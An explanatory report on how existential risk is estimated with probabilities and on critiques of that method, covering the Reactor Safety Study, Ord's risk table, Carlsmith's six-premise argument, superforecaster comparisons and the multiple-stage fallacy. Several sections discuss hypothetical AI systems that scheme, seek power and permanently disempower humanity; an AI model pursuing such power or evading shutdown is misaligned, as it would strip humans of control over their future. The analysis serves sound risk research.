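# Critiques of probabilistic scenario reasoning about existential risk

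## How existential risk came to be estimated with probabilities

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Examples include a large asteroid impact and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Researchers who study these risks usually describe how a catastrophe might come about, split the description into steps or routes, put a probability on each, and combine the probabilities into one figure. Engineers developed this technique for machines such as nuclear reactors, and philosophers later applied it to existential risk.

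A few terms recur throughout this report. A scenario describes a course of events from the present to an outcome, such as a false radar alarm followed by a launch order and a nuclear war. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as not has a credence of 50% in rain. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that a family loses its house to fire this year is tiny, but it is much higher if the kitchen is already burning. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, so if a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $300,000 house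 is an expected loss of $300.

Probabilities of extinction are nearly always credences, or degrees of belief. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people involved could not rule the disaster out and had to act on what they knew. On this view, a probability of catastrophe describes someone's evidence, and two well-informed people can hold different probabilities without either having miscalculated.

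### The Reactor Safety Study

The method grew out of the American nuclear industry's difficulty in showing that severe reactor accidents were unlikely. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power, maintained that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but it had only a poll of experts to support this. Wellock (2021) describes later attempts to estimate the probability in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. One contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which for a fleet of 1,000 reactors could mean two a year. Another estimate ranged from one in a hundred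 million down to one in ten quadrillion. The regulatory staff concluded that both estimates were useless.

In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again. About 60 people spent three years producing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Yudkowsky notes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that the study is widely regarded as the first major attempt at probabilistic risk assessment.

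Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts from a failed system and traces the failure back to possible causes, such as faulty pumps, faulty valves and operator errors. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves break, so they could estimate the failure rate of a whole system that had never failed.

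Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and that emergency cooling fails in 1 out of 100 such cases. The probability of both happening is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The 1 in 100 has to be a conditional probability, the chance that cooling fails given that the pipe has burst. If the burst also floods the cooling pumps, their record in normal conditions is a poor guide to whether they will work.

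Adding up the branches gave a core melt about once in 20,000 years per reactor, or a 1 in 200 chance per year across the hundred reactors the team expected by 1980. Commercial reactors of this type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so nobody could have estimated the rate by counting accidents. The team put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year for all hundred plants together, which it said was about as likely as a meteor killing that many. It left the judgment of whether the public should accept the risk to "a broader segment of society".

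Rasmussen's study drew harsh criticism. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis, whose committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the summary's reassuring tone hid how uncertain the probabilities were. The commission disowned the summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The commission's historical account, *The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the accident with bringing the method back into use.

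One accident could not show whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right, but it did show that engineers had used the trees to find the correct weak spots. An analysis can identify weak spots without giving a reliable total probability, and this is also true of analyses of human extinction.

### From reactors to humanity

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the field its basic vocabulary in 2002. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a recession is a local, endurable one. He defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

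Existential risk includes more than extinction. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops beyond a certain level, for instance because a collapsed civilization has used up the easily extracted coal and oil it would need to rebuild. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization arises but achieves only a narrow range of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilization gradually loses the things people value.

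Bostrom's scheme classes the genocide of a single people as "local terminal" rather than existential. *Calamity Theory*, a book of criticism from the humanities, criticizes this as callous in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*. Bostrom had already written that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, but this does not answer the chapter's objection, which concerns the species-wide viewpoint from which the categories make sense.

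Bostrom described a direct way to estimate the total risk, which was to list the ways things could fail, assign each a probability, and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. He also described indirect checks, such as what the absence of visible alien civilizations might imply about how long civilizations last. He ranked the bangs roughly by likelihood, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, but did not give them individual probabilities. He judged that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided".

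Rasmussen had failure records for pumps and valves, but Bostrom had no comparable records, and waiting will not produce any. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophic from existential risk on this basis: societies can recover from a catastrophe and build better safeguards, but nobody learns from an existential one.

### Ord's table and p(doom)

The best-known set of figures is the work of another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each source of danger will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His main figures were these:

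| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as lasting dystopias or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
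| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

The rows add up to about 19%, a little more than 1 in 6. Adding them counts some futures twice, because more than one disaster could be on its way in the same century. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 18%, which is one minus the product of the chances of escaping each. The remaining gap between 18% and 1 in 6 is within Ord's rounding. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and nuclear war for about half a percent of it.

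The figures are easy to misread. The 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is the chance that nuclear war permanently ends humanity's prospects. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) explained that the chance of a war that kills enormous numbers of people is much higher. The total also assumes that humanity recognizes the danger and responds. Under business as usual, Ord thought the risk would be about twice as high, roughly 1 in 3.

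His figure for AI has a conditional probability inside it. Ord started from the rough expert view that AI able to outperform people at almost every task had about an even chance of arriving within the century. An overall risk of 1 in 10 then implies a risk of about 1 in 5 given that such AI arrives. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later split the AI risk into six premises.)

Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Dividing the AI estimate alone by three gives a total risk of about 12%, and multiplying it by three gives about 36%. Even so, a researcher writing as MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found the margin surprisingly narrow and thought that uncertainty about the order of magnitude itself might be warranted.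 Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, later judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

"P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability someone assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on the discussion site LessWrong. It spread widely in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning about AI in public. People who quote a p(doom) often differ on which outcomes count as doom and what period the estimate covers.

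People still dispute the size of these estimates. In June 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum published an analysis titled *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* Dividing Ord's 1 in 6 by 50,000 gives about 1 in 300,000.

### Why people wanted numbers

One reason to put probabilities on existential risks, despite the uncertainty, is that words hide disagreement. Two ministers can agree that engineered pandemics are "a serious risk" while one means 1 in 30 and the other 1 in 30,000, and they may never find out. Because Ord gave numbers, MichaelA could say exactly where he disagreed. He suspected that 1 in 1,000 was too high for "other environmental damage", and he noticed that it was ten times the figure for natural pandemics. But the 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" was still ambiguous. MichaelA listed five things the term might cover, from a system that schemes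 to seize power to one that faithfully obeys a malicious owner, and could not tell which of them the estimate included.

Numbers also let people compare priorities, which matters because money and careers devoted to one danger are not available for another. Without numbers, people judge the relative size of risks poorly. Yudkowsky cites research from 1978 in which people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at over 300 times the risk from natural ones, so engineered pandemics would still rank higher if he were wrong by a factor of ten. He also contrasted the two risks in his interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

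Expected loss is also a reason to take small probabilities seriously. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, not counting future generations. Bostrom similarly wrote that even a probability of around 1% would merit very serious attention.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can also be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that occurred scores 0.01, while someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Over many forecasts, the scores distinguish knowledgeable forecasters from those who only sound sure.

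This argument is much weaker for extinction than for rain. A reader who replied to MichaelA pointed out that Ord's table contains too few events to test his calibration, and that most of them are very improbable and far off. One could test him on other questions, and the skill might carry over, but that would be weaker evidence than a track record of predicting existential risks.

### Four different complaints

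Critics of these estimates make at least four objections, which often sound like one. A smaller example helps to separate them. A doctor tells a mother that her son has a 10% chance of lasting lung damage because of fumes from a plant beside his school.

She might doubt the figure. Perhaps the doctor took it from a study of adult workers at another plant, and the true risk is 1% or 40%. This is a doubt about reliability, and better data would resolve it.

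She might accept the 10% and still think it leaves something out. When she hears him cough at night, she is afraid, and she believes the fear shows her something true about the danger, perhaps what it would mean for this particular boy to spend his life short of breath. According to the emotional critique, feelings such as fear or grief reveal something about a danger that even a more accurate probability would omit.

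Or she might accept the figure, repeat it correctly to her sister, and still keep sending him to the school. The number may be perfectly good, but she lacks visceral conviction, the bodily sense that a danger is real. A mother making the emotional critique has that feeling and claims to learn from it.

Finally, she might ask who did this. The boy's risk would be the same 10% if pollen caused it, but the plant's owners knew about the fumes, made money from them and never asked the families. According to the relational critique, nobody can understand a danger without knowing who imposes it, who bears it and what relationships are at stake. She might be satisfied if the plant closed, but not if a filter halved the risk.

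The remedies can work against each other. A photograph of a child on a ventilator might give conviction to the mother who feels nothing, but it would do so just as well if the true risk were one in ten thousand.

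## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying

The engineers who wrote the *Reactor Safety Study* multiplied the chance that a pipe bursts by the chance that the cooling fails if it does. The same multiplication works for any number of steps. If A, B and C must all happen for a disaster to occur, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Mathematicians call this the chain rule. It holds for any events at all, including events that make one another more or less likely.

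Suppose a student has an 80% chance of finishing her thesis this year, a 90% chance of passing her exam if she finishes, and a 50% chance of getting a university job if she passes. Her chance of doing all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. If her uncle instead uses the chance that any doctoral student gets a university job, say 10%, for the last step, he gets about 7%, even though he multiplied correctly.

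To apply the chain rule to a catastrophe nobody has seen, someone has to estimate the probability of each step by judgment. Most disputes about the method concern what goes wrong when people make several such judgments in a row.

### Six premises about AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the chain rule to the fear that people will lose control of AI systems and that these will permanently take power from humanity. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization. He set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

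The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and their picture of the world is good enough to show what power over people would gain them. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Here are his six premises, each with his probability that it is true given the ones before it:

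1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage in total: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
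6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On the first, Carlsmith expected a perfectly safe APS system to be very hard to build, but he noted that a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, that researchers had fifty years to work on the problem, and that companies would have legal and commercial reasons not to release a system they distrusted. On the second, the chance of humanity losing power, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of everyone losing control of the future. He also thought that a world in which AI had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

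Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound because his conclusion could be true even if some of his premises were false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A laboratory might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two. He also left out catastrophes that involve no power-seeking AI, such as an obedient AI giving the wrong people too much power. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

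He warned readers not to rely on the number. When he used his low-end and high-end guesses for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he happened to have in mind. He gave numbers anyway because he thought they would make disagreement more productive.

### What the superforecasters' numbers measure

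Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, about the six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists their median answers from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's own from 2021.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
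| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the rows | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build dangerous systems. Multiplying the top three rows gives 42% for them and 21% for him. But they gave the remaining three premises, which cover what would follow, a combined probability of 0.5%, against his 25%. The biggest difference among these is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of power. Carlsmith thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters about it.

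Multiplying the superforecasters' answers for the six premises gives 0.2%, but they put the probability of all six being true at 1%. Part of the gap may come from the use of medians. A median is the middle answer in a group, and multiplying the medians for each step doesn't generally give the median of the forecasters' own products. For example, three forecasters might each estimate the probabilities of two steps. Ana says 10% and 90%, Ben says 90% and 10%, and Carla says 10% and 10%. Each correctly multiplies their own answers, getting 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median answer for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

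Some superforecasters may instead have multiplied their own answers, thought the result was too low and given a higher figure. Good Judgment asked them in its survey whether their product differed from the probability they would have given without breaking the question into steps. The published medians aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities), assuming AGI arrives by 2070. This is compatible with their 1%. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 40%, and multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe by 2200. That is higher than 1%, but it allows another 130 years for things to go wrong and doesn't require all six of Carlsmith's premises.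 It's harder to see why the same people thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI to arrive by 2070. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure they differ enough to justify that.

He lowered his own estimate only a little after seeing these results, because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him. Other reviewers of his report disagreed far more widely, with overall estimates for 2070 ranging from 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) to more than 77%.

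### The multiple-stage fallacy

The reviewer who estimated 77% was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about AI. He suspected that dividing the catastrophe into six steps had made Carlsmith's estimate too low. People at MIRI call this error the multiple-stage fallacy, and their standard example comes from American politics.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article about Donald Trump's bid for the Republican nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning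 the nomination at 2%.

By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. If each of the remaining two was still a coin toss, he had a 25% chance of winning. Bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, objected to the implied 25%, because a candidate who has survived four stages that were expected to eliminate him is probably much stronger than he looked, and the later probabilities should reflect that. He didn't object to the original 2%, since a low forecast might have been reasonable in August and Trump's success surprised many people. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, but he was judging the forecast, which could have been wrong whatever method he had used.

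Yudkowsky thinks people usually make several mistakes together. They judge the probability of a later step as it looks today, when they should imagine the world after all the earlier steps have happened. Even people who know this rule don't change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than living through one. They also avoid extreme numbers. Saying 90% feels overconfident, especially if they have read that people who claim to be 90% sure are often wrong, so they say 60%, and multiplying enough 60%s makes almost anything look impossible. They also treat a step as compulsory when there is a way around it. For example, Trump never faced the convention fight that Silver called the endgame, because he had already won enough delegates.

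A small example shows how large an error the failure to update can cause. Suppose a candidate must win six contests, and two possibilities are equally likely. Either voters really like him and he has a 90% chance in each contest, or his popularity is a fad and he has a 10% chance in each. Before the first contest, his chance of winning any single one of the six is 50%. Someone who multiplies those six chances together will estimate his chance of winning all six at 1.6%.

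The true answer is much higher. If voters really like him, his chance of winning all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If he is a fad, it is about one in a million. The average of the two is about 27%, or 17 times the first answer.

| Contests already won | Chance that voters really like him | Chance of winning the next contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
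| 4 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

Multiplying the last column also gives 27%, so the chain rule works here. The 1.6% figure is wrong because it uses 50% for all six contests, when 50% was right only for the first. After four wins, the candidate has an 81% chance of winning the last two, but an analyst who kept multiplying by one half would put it at 25%.

The size of the error depends on how different the two possibilities are. If the candidate's chance in each contest were 60% when voters like him and 40% when they don't, the right answer would be 2.5%, and 1.6% would be a decent approximation. So a critic who objects that someone has multiplied six numbers also has to say what the steps have in common and how strongly it affects their probabilities.

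Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that a person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those figures, and Soares worried that it depended more on the number of steps than on any facts about AI. He found the same effect in his own estimates, which multiplied to 77% for a three-step version of the argument but 69% when he quickly put numbers on all six steps.

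Carlsmith foresaw this worry and included the three-step version in his report, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. If the number of steps had driven his answer, the shorter argument should have given a higher probability. But he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the versions, and he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't drive his answer.

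The more useful part of the exchange concerns particular steps. Carlsmith had given only a 40% chance that a disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage would lead to humanity permanently losing power, partly because he thought it might frighten governments into acting. Soares expected few such warnings, since he thought an AI able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone. He also doubted that people would heed a warning. He wrote that COVID-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and that governments still hadn't banned the experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. He said he was considering raising his 40% estimate.

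This argument is about how governments behave after a scare, a subject historians and political scientists know something about. If Carlsmith is right, the earlier step makes the later one less likely, because people who have seen the damage try harder to prevent more of it. Automatically raising every later probability to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy would then make the estimate worse.

### Defences of working in steps

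Yudkowsky wrote that he never reasons in stages and advised others not to either. He singled out an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman as a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman had tried to estimate the chance that cryonics would succeed, meaning that a company could freeze him after death and people in the future could revive him. He listed everything that might go wrong, from the collapse of society to the bankruptcy of the company.

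Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, the bankruptcy figure was the chance that the company fails given that society survives. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how likely it would have to be for him to sign up. He agreed that it's hard to fully imagine oneself in a surprising future. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave an example of this difficulty. If Kaufman's body did stay safely frozen for all those years, which Kaufman thought very unlikely, the reason might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would be much more likely to learn how to revive people.

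Kaufman's best evidence comes from business. Companies often predict how many people will buy something by estimating each step separately, such as how many people will visit the website, how many of those will put something in the basket, and how many of those will pay. In his experience, the results aren't perfect but are much better than a single guess at the total. This is good evidence that the method works for online shops, which can count the customers at each step, but weaker evidence that it works for extinction, where there are no such counts.

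Carlsmith's defence was that some claims really do have many parts. Take the prediction that shortly after you win the lottery, a shark will eat you on New Year's Day while lightning strikes you. If someone judged that as a single event and said 5%, splitting it up would show that the number was far too high. Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument into as many steps as it really has. When a hidden factor links several steps, such as a very sudden jump in AI abilities or general incompetence in governments, he would make it a separate premise. But he doubted that such factors link every step. For example, how hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious connection with how soon somebody builds it.

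A more recent dispute shows that merely promising to condition properly helps little. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and split its argument into five stages. He gave 90% to someone building superintelligent AI, 30% to ordinary training failing to make it safe, 30% to better methods failing as well, 40% to nobody shutting it down after a near miss, and 80% to the AI being able to overpower humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the fallacy, said he was conditioning on each earlier failure, and noted that people also make the opposite error of finding a detailed story more believable than they should.

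Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that Bentham's Bulldog had committed the fallacy anyway. Bentham's Bulldog had recommended taking "the outside view on each step", which meant treating each step with the same general uncertainty as any hard question. Harms thought this was a poor way to judge a step that comes after several surprises, because the surprises are evidence.

Harms also noticed that the five stages left out disasters caused by people misusing AI, whose chance Bentham's Bulldog had separately put at 8%. That is about three times the 2.6% he got by multiplying the stages. Carlsmith's warning about lower bounds applies here, because a reader who remembered only the 2.6% would miss most of the danger that Bentham's Bulldog believed in.

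### Counting the ways to die, and the ways to survive

People who want a high number can also get one by listing routes to catastrophe. If there are six independent routes and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If each has a 2% chance, the total is 11%. Someone who has no idea how likely a route is may well say 10% because 2% sounds complacent, and the mistake grows with every route on the list. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and it is harder to catch because people often say only that there are many ways for things to go wrong and never write the numbers down.

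Harms gave a version in which the steps are years. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 decides that a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. Hardly anyone would call that estimate pessimistic, but using it for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

A person can get a small risk by listing what must go wrong, or a large one by listing what must go right. Soares advised doing both. He sketched a list of things humanity might need to survive to 2070: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and AI researchers who take the danger seriously and know what they're doing. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. The same person might have accepted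 Carlsmith's premises and got a 5% chance of catastrophe. One of the two answers must be badly wrong, and she wouldn't have discovered this by making only one list.

Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three items. People might survive with only ten years to prepare, or mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving when at least one item is missing. The overall chance of survival is then 22.5% plus 40% of the remaining 77.5%, or 53.5%, still assuming that having all three guarantees survival. The estimated risk falls from 77.5% to 46.5%.

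Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which a good player tries to reach a strong position and not just avoid losing on the next turn. Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to ask whether some particular AI would take over. He wanted them to ask how humanity could reach a state in which no company or government would ever release such a system. If dozens of groups can build one, it isn't enough for most of them to be careful. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30%. Carlsmith agreed that the number of groups matters, but thought that asking about a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, including wars and deliberate misuse.

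The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also start from survival in their paper *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, it might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably spot the dangerous systems and switch them off.

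Since any one of these would be enough, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, and the chance of that is again a product. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the others have failed, the risk is 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 66%. Soares would still see the old problem here, because middling answers again produce a low risk, whereas his own list was of things that must all go right. The four stories show more clearly than a single chain where an optimist's confidence comes from. Someone who relies on a ban and someone who relies on AI having harmless goals might both put the risk at 6%, but they would want governments to do different things.

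### Which premises people disagree about

Carlsmith wrote his premises down, but most people who argue about AI never do. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to recover such premises from interviews in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results with the source and produced a final version. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

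The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (how things are now), forecast (how they will be), causal (what leads to what), definitional (what a word means), and evaluative (what is good or bad). When a guest's argument depended on an unstated assumption, the models added it and marked it as implicit.

The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and had the models look for where the two were incompatible. They paid special attention to root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement in the pair. The table's middle columns cover existential risk, and its last column covers every AI topic on the podcast.

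| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements | How often speakers left it implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 9.1% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 42.5% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

Optimists and pessimists spend a lot of time on present facts but seldom disagree about them. About two-thirds of their root disagreements are over causes and forecasts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told Fridman that AI will improve gradually and that good systems will protect people from bad ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can control a superintelligent system forever, and that humanity gets no second chance after an extinction. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to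 keep up and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

The superforecasters and Carlsmith differed most over whether people would stop a disaster before it became permanent, but they also differed over values. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it 95%, while the superforecasters gave it only 40%. That difference might never have come up on a podcast. Speakers left over 40% of their evaluative premises unspoken, presumably because they thought them obvious, and the sixth premise looks like one they would leave out for the same reason. Writing out every step and asking people to put a number on it makes such a hidden disagreement hard to miss.

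Koçak and colleagues say that they study the reasons people give, which may not be the reasons that persuaded them. They also mention other scholars' criticism that earlier diagrams of people's beliefs about cause and effect left out affect, the emotional reactions that explain why someone commits to a course of action. The five types of premise have no separate place for such reactions either. If a guest says he lies awake thinking about what AI will do to his children, the models can record a forecast that AI will harm them and a judgment that this would be bad. Yann LeCun would agree with the judgment and dispute the forecast, but the models would not record the worry that keeps the guest awake as a further difference between the two men.

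## What a single probability of catastrophe means and how far it can be trusted

Carlsmith's reviewers estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at anywhere from 1 in 5 million to more than 77%. It isn't obvious what any of these estimates means, since the period up to 2070 will happen only once and we can't count how often catastrophe occurs over repeated trials.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) explain in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that people use the word "probability" in two ways. A frequentist means how often something happens over many trials, such as coin tosses. Nobody can measure that for human extinction. A Bayesian means a credence, or degree of confidence, which starts from a prior guess and changes by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. If Maria has a 10% credence in extinction this century, she is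 as confident of it as she would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. People often test such claims by betting, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a market on human extinction anyway and asked its users to trade "in good faith".

If humanity survives, that won't refute Maria, because she gave survival a 90% chance. But some errors can be found without waiting to see what happens, by checking whether a person's estimates are consistent. Suppose Ben gives a one in a million chance to AI killing everyone this century. He also gives 1% to an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. The last two estimates imply a 1 in 100,000 chance (1% × 1/1,000) of both the attack and extinction, which is ten times the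 chance he gave extinction overall. He has to change at least one of the three estimates.

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just heard, and adds that asking for a percentage may raise estimates because people rarely say "0.00001%". At least one of the medians is wildly wrong, and many of these people seem to have had no settled belief for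 either question to measure.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

A credence can also be consistent and still have almost no evidence behind it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is true of every estimate of extinction from AI. They don't mind academics making such forecasts, but they object to governments acting on them. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, people would ask for the evidence. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, especially if the burdens fall unevenly, as they would if it stopped companies from openly releasing their AI models.

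A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, calculating from a theory, or showing a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for AI.

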